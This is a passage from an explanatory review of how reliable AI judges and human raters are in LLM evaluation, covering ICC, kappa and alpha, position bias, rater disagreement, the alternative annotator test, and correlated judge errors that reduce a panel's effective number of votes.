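With variances of 4 for items, 1 for graders and 3 for the residual, a single rating has an ICC of 4/8, or 0.50. The average of four graders has an ICC of 4/5, or 0.80. Another version of the ICC measures only consistency and omits V_grader, which raises the single-rating ICC to 4/7, or 0.57. Omitting it is reasonable if the same panel scores every model, but not if different graders score different models or if a fixed score decides whether a model passes.

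Readers can therefore learn little from a published ICC unless they know which of these it is. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, reports both kinds of figure for nine people who scored 300 responses from 0 to 100. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, and the ICC of the nine raters' average was 0.996. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the second figure from the first: 9 × 0.967/(1 + 8 × 0.967) = 0.996. The match suggests that the nine were about equally severe, because differences in severity would lower this ICC but not the correlations.

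Averaging adds little here, since any one of the nine graders would have done almost as well. With less reliable graders, it matters much more whether the reported figure is for one grader or for the average. The creativity ratings behind *PainterBench* had a reliability of 0.39 for one person and 0.84 for an average of eight, and a reader who saw only the second figure might think that each person was fairly dependable.

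An ICC also depends on how much the items differ. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the AI panel had an ICC of 0.944, close to the students' 0.957. But on individual benchmarks, the AI panel's ICC was 0.963 for toxic language, 0.632 for MT-Bench (open-ended questions) and 0.573 for summaries. The students' ICC was at least 0.88 on every benchmark. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion". The pooled figure is high largely because tasks with clear answers have widely spread scores, which dominate the variance. The paper describes the AI judges' ICCs as panel figures, which suggests that they measure the reliability of the six judges' average. If so, a single judge's score for a summary has a reliability of only about 0.18.

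When scores are close together, the ICC can be low even when the average error is small. On MT-Bench, the judges' average score differed from the students' by 8.5 per cent of the scale, compared with 10.2 per cent on a test of sentence similarity. Yet the ICC between the two averages was 0.52 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on sentence similarity.

The study mainly tested whether the grading scale affects agreement between humans and AI judges. Every grader scored every item on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The ICC between the students' average and the judges' average was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Li and colleagues conclude that 0 to 5 gives the best alignment. The evidence for this as a general rule is weak, because the gap between 0.853 and 0.840 comes from 150 items with no confidence intervals, and the best scale varied by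 task. The 0 to 10 scale did best on MT-Bench and 0 to 100 on sentence similarity. The evidence is stronger that scores from different scales are not interchangeable. When a judge scored all the MT-Bench items on the three scales, the ICC between its own scores averaged 0.74, and it was 0.48 for the small model Mistral-7B.

### A judge's agreement with itself

Evaluators can measure a judge's agreement with itself, with other judges or with people, and a high figure for one does not imply high figures for the others. Self-agreement is the easiest to measure because it needs no second grader.

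Tiwari's study shows that a judge can repeat its own scores almost perfectly and still agree poorly with people. Besides the nine people, two small AI judges scored the 300 responses three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3 per cent, but their correlations with the human average were only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA-3-8B, the more consistent judge, had the weaker correlation, and its scores were 23 points too high on average. Noise cannot explain such weak correlations, since both the human average and the judges' scores were highly repeatable. The result may not extend to stronger judges. The study is a single-author preprint, and all the responses came from a version of GPT-2, a very small and old model.

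Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same problem in a much larger study, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. Most of its tests asked a judge which of two responses was better. For some judges, they repeated the comparisons three to five times. They call the agreement between repeats test-retest reliability and measured it with Krippendorff's alpha. They also presented pairs in both orders. Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the response shown first.

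Two judges had test-retest reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, and also the largest position bias, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Swapping the order of the two responses changed Qwen's verdict in 19 per cent of cases on MT-Bench and 37 per cent on the harder JudgeBench. Repeating a comparison in the same order can't detect this bias, because a judge that always chose the first response would have perfect test-retest reliability.

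Norman and colleagues also looked for a preference for longer responses and found almost none. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. However, they tested only one set of instructions. They also turned off or limited the judges' step-by-step reasoning in every test, so the results may differ for judges that reason before answering.

Repeating the same prompt is an easy test of whether a grader agrees with itself. A harder test changes something that should not matter, such as the scale or the language. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated responses from English into five other languages. Six judges then answered yes or no on whether each response was safe, helpful and culturally sensitive, and whether it refused the request, gave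 warnings and explained itself. One group of 300 requests concerned automated decisions about people and advice in regulated fields such as finance. A second group of 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics.

GPT-4o mini judged the safety of its own responses to the regulated requests, and its verdicts agreed across languages 100 per cent of the time. The study gives no alpha for these verdicts, evidently because they were all the same and alpha can't be calculated without variation. They therefore don't show which responses were safer.

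### Agreement between judges

Vishnubhotla and colleagues then compared the six judges with one another. These are the results for the English responses, with percent agreement in brackets.

| Criterion | Alpha, regulated advice and decisions | Alpha, violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Refusal | 0.40 (100%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
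| Warnings | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Explanation | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The judges agreed fairly well about overt harm but no better than chance about whether regulated advice was safe. Results in the other languages were similar. Refusals were so rare among the regulated requests that agreement on refusals rounds to 100 per cent, yet alpha was only 0.40, another case of the kappa paradox. The paradox does not fully explain the chance-level agreement on safety, because the judges disagreed on about a quarter of those comparisons.

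Much of the disagreement about safety probably comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the regulated responses unsafe because a language model should not give such advice. Most of the other judges' verdicts were "safe". The rubric asked whether the response was safe without defining the term, and the judges apparently applied different definitions. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show whether Haiku was too strict or the others were too lenient. Averaging the six verdicts would give a number that matches neither definition.

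High agreement between judges isn't evidence of accuracy. In Tiwari's study, the two judges' scores correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than either judge's scores did with the human average.

A single coefficient for a mixed panel can hide such differences. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) calculates Fleiss' kappa for one human screener and three passes of the same model. Three of the six pairs in that panel compare the model with itself, so a consistent model raises the coefficient even if it often disagrees with the human. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) avoids this by separately reporting agreement between its two human raters, among its three models, and between humans and models.

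### Agreement with human ratings

Developers of AI judges usually report how often a judge's verdict matches a human label. Norman and colleagues compared this match rate, which they call exact match, with Cohen's kappa on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which human experts preferred one response or declared a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a good and a bad response.

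On MT-Bench, the judges' exact match with the experts ranged from 79 to 85 per cent, but every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and matched the experts 85 per cent of the time. The average gap between exact match and kappa was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

On MT-Bench, chance agreement can explain only part of the gap between exact match and kappa, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If the three possible verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Judges with 85 per cent exact match have reported kappas near 0.48, which implies only about 65 per cent agreement with the experts. The likely reason is that exact match leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa includes them. Roughly half of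 the gap would then come from ties that the judges failed to recognise, and the rest from the correction for chance.

On the other two benchmarks, the correction for chance accounts for most of the gap between percent agreement and kappa. When two answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50 per cent, and kappa is lower than percent agreement by exactly the share of disagreements. The gap therefore grows as judges become less accurate. GPT-4o disagreed with 33 per cent of the JudgeBench labels, and its kappa was 36 points below its percent agreement.

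The choice of benchmark also changed which judges looked best. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places (the preprint's abstract says 14). MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Some of this movement is probably noise, because the 21 judges' kappas lie within 13.5 points of one another on MT-Bench (they are spread over 60 points on JudgeBench) and the study gives no confidence intervals. The benchmarks also test different things, since a judge can predict which answer people will prefer without being able to tell which is correct. Norman and colleagues therefore advise testing a judge on at least two contrasting benchmarks. They also recommend reporting kappa alongside exact match, swapping the order of responses and repeating each run at least three times.

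Agreement with people can vary just as much between criteria within one task. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappa on the seven criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. An evaluator who relied on overall kappa would not know which criteria still needed human graders.

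The level of agreement needed depends on whether the scores will be used to compare individual responses or whole models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded legal answers from 15 models on a scale from 1 to 5. Its agreement with human experts on single answers was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.635 and an alpha of 0.667, and 17 per cent of its grades differed from theirs by more than a point. But its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.88 with the experts' ranking. GPT-5.4 was also stricter than the experts, by 0.70 points on its own answers and by 0.48 on average for the other models. Relative to the other models, it therefore scored itself about a fifth of a point lower than the experts did.

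## Is disagreement between human raters error?

Evaluators usually check an AI judge against human ratings, but people often disagree about the same response. One explanation is that the response has a correct label and some raters missed it because they were tired, careless or confused. A majority vote then usually recovers the correct label, as in Condorcet's theorem, and adding raters makes the vote more dependable. Another explanation is that the raters all understood the response but applied different, defensible standards. A majority vote then records the more popular standard and discards the evidence of any other.

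One dataset can contain both kinds of disagreement, so an evaluator has to tell them apart before deciding how to handle each.

### A hundred opinions on each item

Five ratings are too few to show whether a 3–2 split is due to chance. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, therefore built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For about two thirds of the items, crowd workers read a short text and decided whether a statement about it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

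One text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and raters judged the statement that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Five earlier annotators had voted 3–2 that this was correct, but the 100 new raters split 50–50 between "correct" and "neither". Adding raters would only measure the split more precisely. With 10,000 raters, the margin of error would fall from about 10 percentage points to about 1, but the choice of majority label would still be close to random.

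Another text describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The earlier annotators had again voted 3–2 for "correct", but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neither", so five raters were too few for this item.

Careless raters could also produce splits, so Nie and his co-authors screened the workers with easy items on which earlier raters had almost all agreed. They kept inserting such items during the main task and blocked anyone who scored badly on them. Workers' average accuracy on these items levelled off at around 92 per cent. An error rate of 8 per cent could account for all seven dissenters on the headphones item, but not for fifty on the parachute item.

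Splits this deep are less common than the dataset might suggest. Most of its items come from two older collections, and Nie and colleagues chose them because the original five annotators had split 3–2. The new majority differed from the old one on 25 per cent of the items from one collection and 32 per cent from the other, but the items where the majority changed make up only 4 to 5 per cent of the collections' development sets. The remaining third of ChaosNLI was not selected for disagreement. Raters of those items chose the likelier of two explanations for an event, and they tended to be either nearly unanimous or deeply divided.

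### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Safety ratings show the same mixture. In DICES-350, 123 people each rated the safety of a chatbot's replies in the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke it. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.20 on a sample of these conversations. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of all 123 ratings would still have a reliability of about 0.97. The share of raters who find a reply unsafe is therefore highly repeatable, even though two raters often disagree.

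In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind this disagreement. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicts that rater's labels from what happens in the conversation, then compared these rules with rules fitted to gold labels from safety experts.

Some raters labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. They had misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions or more training could correct this. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful claim, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the safety policy did not clearly cover them, so whoever writes the policy has to decide such cases.

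Ratings also differed by age and education. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a reply that recommended tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice, but raters with less education did not.

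For most demographic groups, Oesterling and colleagues found replies that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority called safe. Reporting the share of "unsafe" ratings in each group would keep this information, which a majority label erases. The explanations are less certain than the ratings, because the rules are statistical summaries, the raters did not explain their reasoning, and comparing many groups on only 350 conversations is likely to produce some differences by chance. It can also be hard to separate an unclear policy from a conflict of values, because clarifying the policy often means choosing between values.

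### Severity, drift and halo effects

Raters can disagree even when they would rank the responses in the same order, because some are consistently stricter than others. Analysts estimate each rater's strictness with a mixed-effects model, which divides the variance in ratings into the same components as the ICC.

Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (July 2026) attribute 27 to 33 per cent of the variance in ratings of *L2-Bench*, their language-teaching benchmark, to stable differences in how severely raters judge. The 221 raters, practitioners from 45 countries, rated how authentic the benchmark's tasks were and how adequate its marking criteria were. Each gave only six or seven ratings on average. The share could be quite different for ratings of AI responses.

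A severity effect of that size could easily distort a comparison between models. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and severity accounts for 30 per cent of their variance. Severity then has a standard deviation of √0.3, or about 0.55 points. If one rater scores all of model A's responses and another scores all of model B's, their severity will differ by about 0.6 points on average. Two equally good models would appear to differ by that much even if each rater scored thousands of responses.

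Edgell and colleagues attribute the differences to practitioners applying different teaching frameworks. That may be true, but two people with identical views can also use a five-point scale differently. If the raters saw comparable items, an evaluator can subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores. This removes harmless differences in how raters use the scale, but it also removes any strictness that a rater holds on principle.

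Drift is a change in a rater's standards over time. Someone who has just read fifty violent responses may find the next mild threat harmless. If that person rates all of model A's responses before model B's, the drift will look like a difference between the models. Evaluators can prevent this confusion by shuffling the responses, and can detect drift by having the rater score some early responses again later.

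A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a response influences ratings of separate qualities. A courteous response might get a higher mark for accuracy. This inflates the correlations between qualities, as a judge's harshness on a single pass does. Adding raters will not help if courtesy impresses all of them. Having different people rate each quality reduces the problem, although each may still be swayed by the response's tone.

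### Clinicians rating chatbot replies

Experts with similar training can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists each rated 360 AI-written replies about mental health on eight factors. They had similar training and a shared, calibrated rubric, but the ICC ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where safety rules are relatively clear, and least about ADHD, where guidelines are looser. According to the preprint, they probably disagreed because they tolerated different levels of clinical risk and had different views on how directive a chatbot should be.

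Much of the disagreement between the three psychiatrists was systematic, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The preprint concludes that neither aggregation nor a larger pool of raters can resolve it. This is too strong if part of the gap comes from some psychiatrists scoring consistently lower than others. All three rated every reply, so a constant difference would cancel out when comparing two chatbots. But averaging cannot settle whether a chatbot should direct a suicidal user to a hotline at once or keep the conversation going. With only three raters, it is also hard to tell whether a disagreement reflects a common division in the profession or one person's unusual views.

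Clinicians agreed with each other far more when validating VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.77 among clinicians who rated the same simulated conversations using categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". According to *VERA-MH* (2026), narrowing the rubric's questions and arranging them in a flow helped AI judges reach a similar level of agreement with the clinicians.

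The contrast suggests that experts' agreement depends heavily on what they have to decide, but it does not isolate the rubric's effect, because the studies also used different raters, replies and scales. A tight rubric can produce agreement because the people who wrote it have already settled disputed questions, making value judgements that would otherwise fall to the raters. Clinicians may then agree on what the rubric requires while still disagreeing about how they would treat the user themselves.

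### Does a judge agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

No judge can match every rater when the raters disagree. Researchers therefore often treat agreement between humans as a ceiling, and accept a judge that agrees with people nearly as much as people agree with each other.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, used this test for a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattering users or presenting themselves as a replacement for human company. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge. Three pairs of people from the research group each labelled 30 responses, so all 90 responses had two human labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between the human raters and 0.71 between the judge and the humans. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

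The published counts can be used to work out how often the judge contradicted both raters, which the two kappas don't show. Each label is either "violation" or "no violation", so when two raters disagree, the judge must agree with exactly one of them. The raters disagreed on 10 responses, which account for 10 of the judge's 156 agreements with individual raters. The other 146 came from the 80 responses on which both raters gave the same label, where the judge agreed with either both raters or neither. The judge therefore agreed with both raters on 73 of those responses and contradicted both on 7. The table shows the same calculation for a second study with 180 new responses.

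| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 90 | 180 |
| Raters agree, judge gives the same label | 73 | 136 |
| Raters agree, judge contradicts both | 7 | 20 |
| Raters disagree, judge sides with one | 10 | 24 |
| Kappa between humans | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Kappa between judge and humans | 0.71 | 0.65 |

A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so human agreement is not really a ceiling. If Claude had matched the raters on all 80 responses where they agreed in the first study, it would have agreed with individual raters 94 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent between the raters themselves. The responses where a judge contradicts both raters are therefore more informative than the gap between the kappas, and are the obvious ones to reread.

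Ninety responses are enough to identify a very poor judge but too few to show that a good one is equal to a human rater. A rough 95 per cent interval from the counts in the first study puts the judge's kappa between 0.2 below and 0.1 above the humans'. Even this interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of raters, which clearly mattered, since kappa for the three human pairs ranged from 0.63 to 0.93. All six raters belonged to the group that built the benchmark, and people outside it might agree less.

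The second study has only 20 responses for each type of violation, but it suggests where the judge is weaker. The two raters agreed on 18 of the 20 responses checked for flattery, and Claude disagreed with them on 5 of those 18. Two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each disagreed with them on 6.

It is also unfair to compare the judge with the majority of the raters but the raters with one another individually. Suppose three raters and a judge each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors. Any two raters agree 68 per cent of the time, but the judge agrees with the majority of the raters 74 per cent of the time. The judge therefore appears better than the raters, although it is only as good as they are. In *L2-Bench*, the judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the practitioners' majority, while alpha among the practitioners was 0.36. Edgell and colleagues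 warn that these figures are not directly comparable.

Counting ratings can overstate the size of such a test. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judges agreed with humans at least as much as three human annotators agreed with one another. The check produced 1,600 scoring samples, but they came from 80 outputs, each scored on 20 safety principles. Scores on the same output are probably related, so the evidence is weaker than 1,600 independent cases would provide.

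Similar coefficients can also hide serious disagreements. In the VERA-MH validation, adding GPT-4o as another rater changed the clinicians' agreement coefficient by only 0.01. But in the most common type of disagreement between GPT-4o and a clinician, GPT-4o rated as high potential for harm what the clinician rated as best practice. This type made up about a fifth of the 232 disagreements.

### The alternative annotator test

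"About as well as humans" leaves open how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, compare the judge and that rater with the remaining raters. For labels, the better one is whichever matches more of them. For numerical scores, it is whichever is closer to them.
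3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

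The choice of ε can change the verdict on the same ratings. Suppose the judge does better than one rater on 20 of 100 items, worse on 25, and ties on 55. The judge then does at least as well as the rater on a 0.75 share of items, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 0.80. To win, the judge's share must be significantly above the rater's share minus ε. With ε = 0.1, that threshold is 0.70, and the judge exceeds it by only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. With ε = 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.60, and the judge wins before the correction for multiple tests.

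The allowance exists because human ratings cost more than the judge's, so a judge that passes is good enough for its price. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, which gives a judge that replaces experts the most leeway. A smaller allowance may be more appropriate for safety ratings, where evaluators often hire experts because mistakes can have serious consequences.

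Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method, but an overall pass could hide failures on particular qualities. One dataset contained expert ratings of AI-written emotional support for queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed on the dataset as a whole, but when they tested the ten rated qualities separately, every model failed on four of them.

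The test also assumes that agreement with the group is what matters. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their scoring rule always gives the raters' majority vote for labels and their mean for numerical scores. That is the right target if disagreement is error. But if raters hold different defensible standards, a judge can get a perfect score without ever representing the minority. The paper offers a modified version of the test for such tasks.

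Omar and colleagues' *AltRA-Test* adapts the method to datasets in which different people rated different items. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's rating, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10 per cent. For instance, if alpha among humans is 0.60, the data must show that it stays above 0.56 after the replacement.

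Across 20 datasets and 18 more recent models, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 if each judge used its best prompting method. One image dataset had gold labels, so Omar and colleagues could compare the test results with the judges' accuracy. Eight of the nine judge set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

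But when people barely agree, passing the test means little. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha among humans fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. DICES-350 is right at that minimum. When a judge's rating replaced one human rating in three, alpha fell for ten of the eleven judges, in one case from 0.20 to 0.06. Those ten judges agreed with the raters less than the raters agreed with one another.

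Omar and colleagues also simulated two groups of raters with different correct answers. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did if the larger group dominated the pool. When a judge is supposed to represent both groups, they recommend running the test separately within each, which requires at least three ratings per item from each group.

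## How much do extra judges add if they make the same mistakes?

If most of a panel's error is shared, extra judges add very little, even though the panel agrees closely and looks highly reliable.

Suppose a judge's score for a response is the sum of three unrelated parts: true quality (variance 0.4), an error that every judge makes on that response (variance 0.3), and the judge's private error (variance 0.3). Two judges share the first two parts, and the total variance is 1, so their scores correlate at 0.7. An evaluator who enters 0.7 in the Spearman-Brown formula gets a reliability of 0.95 for the average of nine judges.

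However, averaging nine judges shrinks only the private error. The variance of their mean is 0.4 (true quality) + 0.3 (shared error) + 0.3/9 (private error), or 0.733. The squared correlation between the mean and true quality is therefore 0.4/0.733, or 0.55.

| Judges averaged | Reliability by Spearman-Brown | Squared correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
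| 9 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The formula correctly predicts that another nine judges of the same kind would give almost the same averages, but they would also repeat the shared error.

If true quality had a variance of 0.7 and the judges shared no error, their scores would also correlate at 0.7. The mean of nine judges' scores would then have a squared correlation of 0.95 with true quality. An evaluator needs gold labels to tell these two panels apart.

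### The effective number of votes

With gold labels, an evaluator can calculate each judge's errors and see how strongly they correlate. Suppose k judges have errors with the same variance V and an average correlation of φ. The error in their mean then has a variance of V × (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The mean of n independent judges would have an error variance of V/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

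n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In the example, each judge's error has a variance of 0.6, half of it shared, so φ is 0.5. Nine judges therefore count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent votes. As the number of judges k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ, so adding more of these judges can never provide more than two. The limit is four votes if φ is 0.25 and ten if φ is 0.1. Here φ is the correlation between the judges' errors, not the correlation of 0.7 between their scores.

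The formula comes from survey research, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so interviewing everyone on one street reveals less about a city than interviewing the same number of people scattered across it. In 1985, Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler derived the same limit for expert opinion, showing that any number of experts whose errors correlate at ρ are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones.

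### Nine judges from seven model families

Guneet Kohli of Apple applied the formula to nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a May 2026 preprint. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human labels per item, and Kohli treated the majority human label as correct. On the MNLI part, where the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a text, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The nine judges were therefore worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five of them were already worth 1.96, and adding any number of similar judges would not raise the total above about 2.6.

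In Kohli's study, a majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8 per cent. Kohli also simulated independent judges, giving each one the pattern of mistakes that the real judge made on easy, medium and hard items. The simulation predicted that the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time and that all nine judges would be wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000. The real judges were all wrong on 51.

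Kohli found the same shortfall on the other two parts of ChaosNLI and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

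Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. When people divide almost evenly on an item, nine judges who all choose the minority's answer are all marked wrong. But this cannot explain most of the result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, had the lowest effective number of votes of the four datasets.

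Kohli also tried to close the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges by combining the votes in other ways. One was the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes themselves. Another used gold labels to identify accurate judges and gave their votes more weight. These two methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap. A third, which set the weights from the correlations between judges' errors, closed 21 per cent on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

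Giving all the weight to the best judge would raise accuracy on SNLI from 77.7 to 84.2 per cent and close 46 per cent of the gap. Part of the panel's problem on SNLI is therefore that weaker judges outvoted a much better one. Relying on the best judge is also a weighting scheme, so the results do not quite support Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. Finding the best judge requires gold labels, but so did calculating the accuracy weights.

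The preprint recommends caution whenever the effective number of judges is less than half the actual number. This rule is much stricter for larger panels. Nine judges fail it if their errors correlate above 0.125, while three judges fail only above 0.5, so the correlation φ is more useful for comparing panels of different sizes. Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilised after about 200 labelled items, so the check requires fairly little labelling.

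### Different developers, similar mistakes

Choosing judges from different developers, which evaluators often do to avoid shared errors, made little difference in Kohli's panel. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between two models from the same family and at 0.39 on average between models from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

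Elliot Kim and colleagues had documented the same tendency on a much larger scale, across more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On some benchmarks, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) summarises the work as showing that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore improve each vote while making the votes less independent.

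Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a judge with a different design would make different mistakes. They compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas ordinary AI judges can reason before they answer. On all seven datasets that used ordered rating scales, which covered material such as essays, dialogues and assistant replies, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For one set of assistant replies, the weighted kappa averaged 0.66 among Jev and the three language models, and 0.31 between those four judges and people.

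Ratings of English learners' essays give an example of such a shared error. In the human labels, 36 per cent of the ratings were in the top two of five levels, but Jev and the three language models each gave those levels at most 4.2 per cent of the time. Averaging these judges' ratings would produce a stable score that was far too low. Not all the decision models share the problem, since one version of the Decider matched the human labels about as often as the human raters matched one another.

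Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the judges' rubric left out, but they call this explanation exploratory. If they are right, adding the missing conventions to the rubric would help more than adding judges, since every judge reads the same incomplete instructions.

### How many people are 32 judges worth?

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the ChaosNLI experiment in September 2026 with 32 mostly newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested a different panel of 32 judges on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They calculated three effective sizes for each panel.

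| What the effective size compares | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong verdicts | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Error in estimating how people's labels divide | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Variety of the judges' errors | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The first row uses the Kish formula, as Kohli did. On the three ChaosNLI tasks, the 32 judges were equivalent to about 2 independent votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges. This implies an average error correlation between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the smaller panel. The correlation may be higher because the larger panel included several versions of the same models, such as four from Moonshot's Kimi series.

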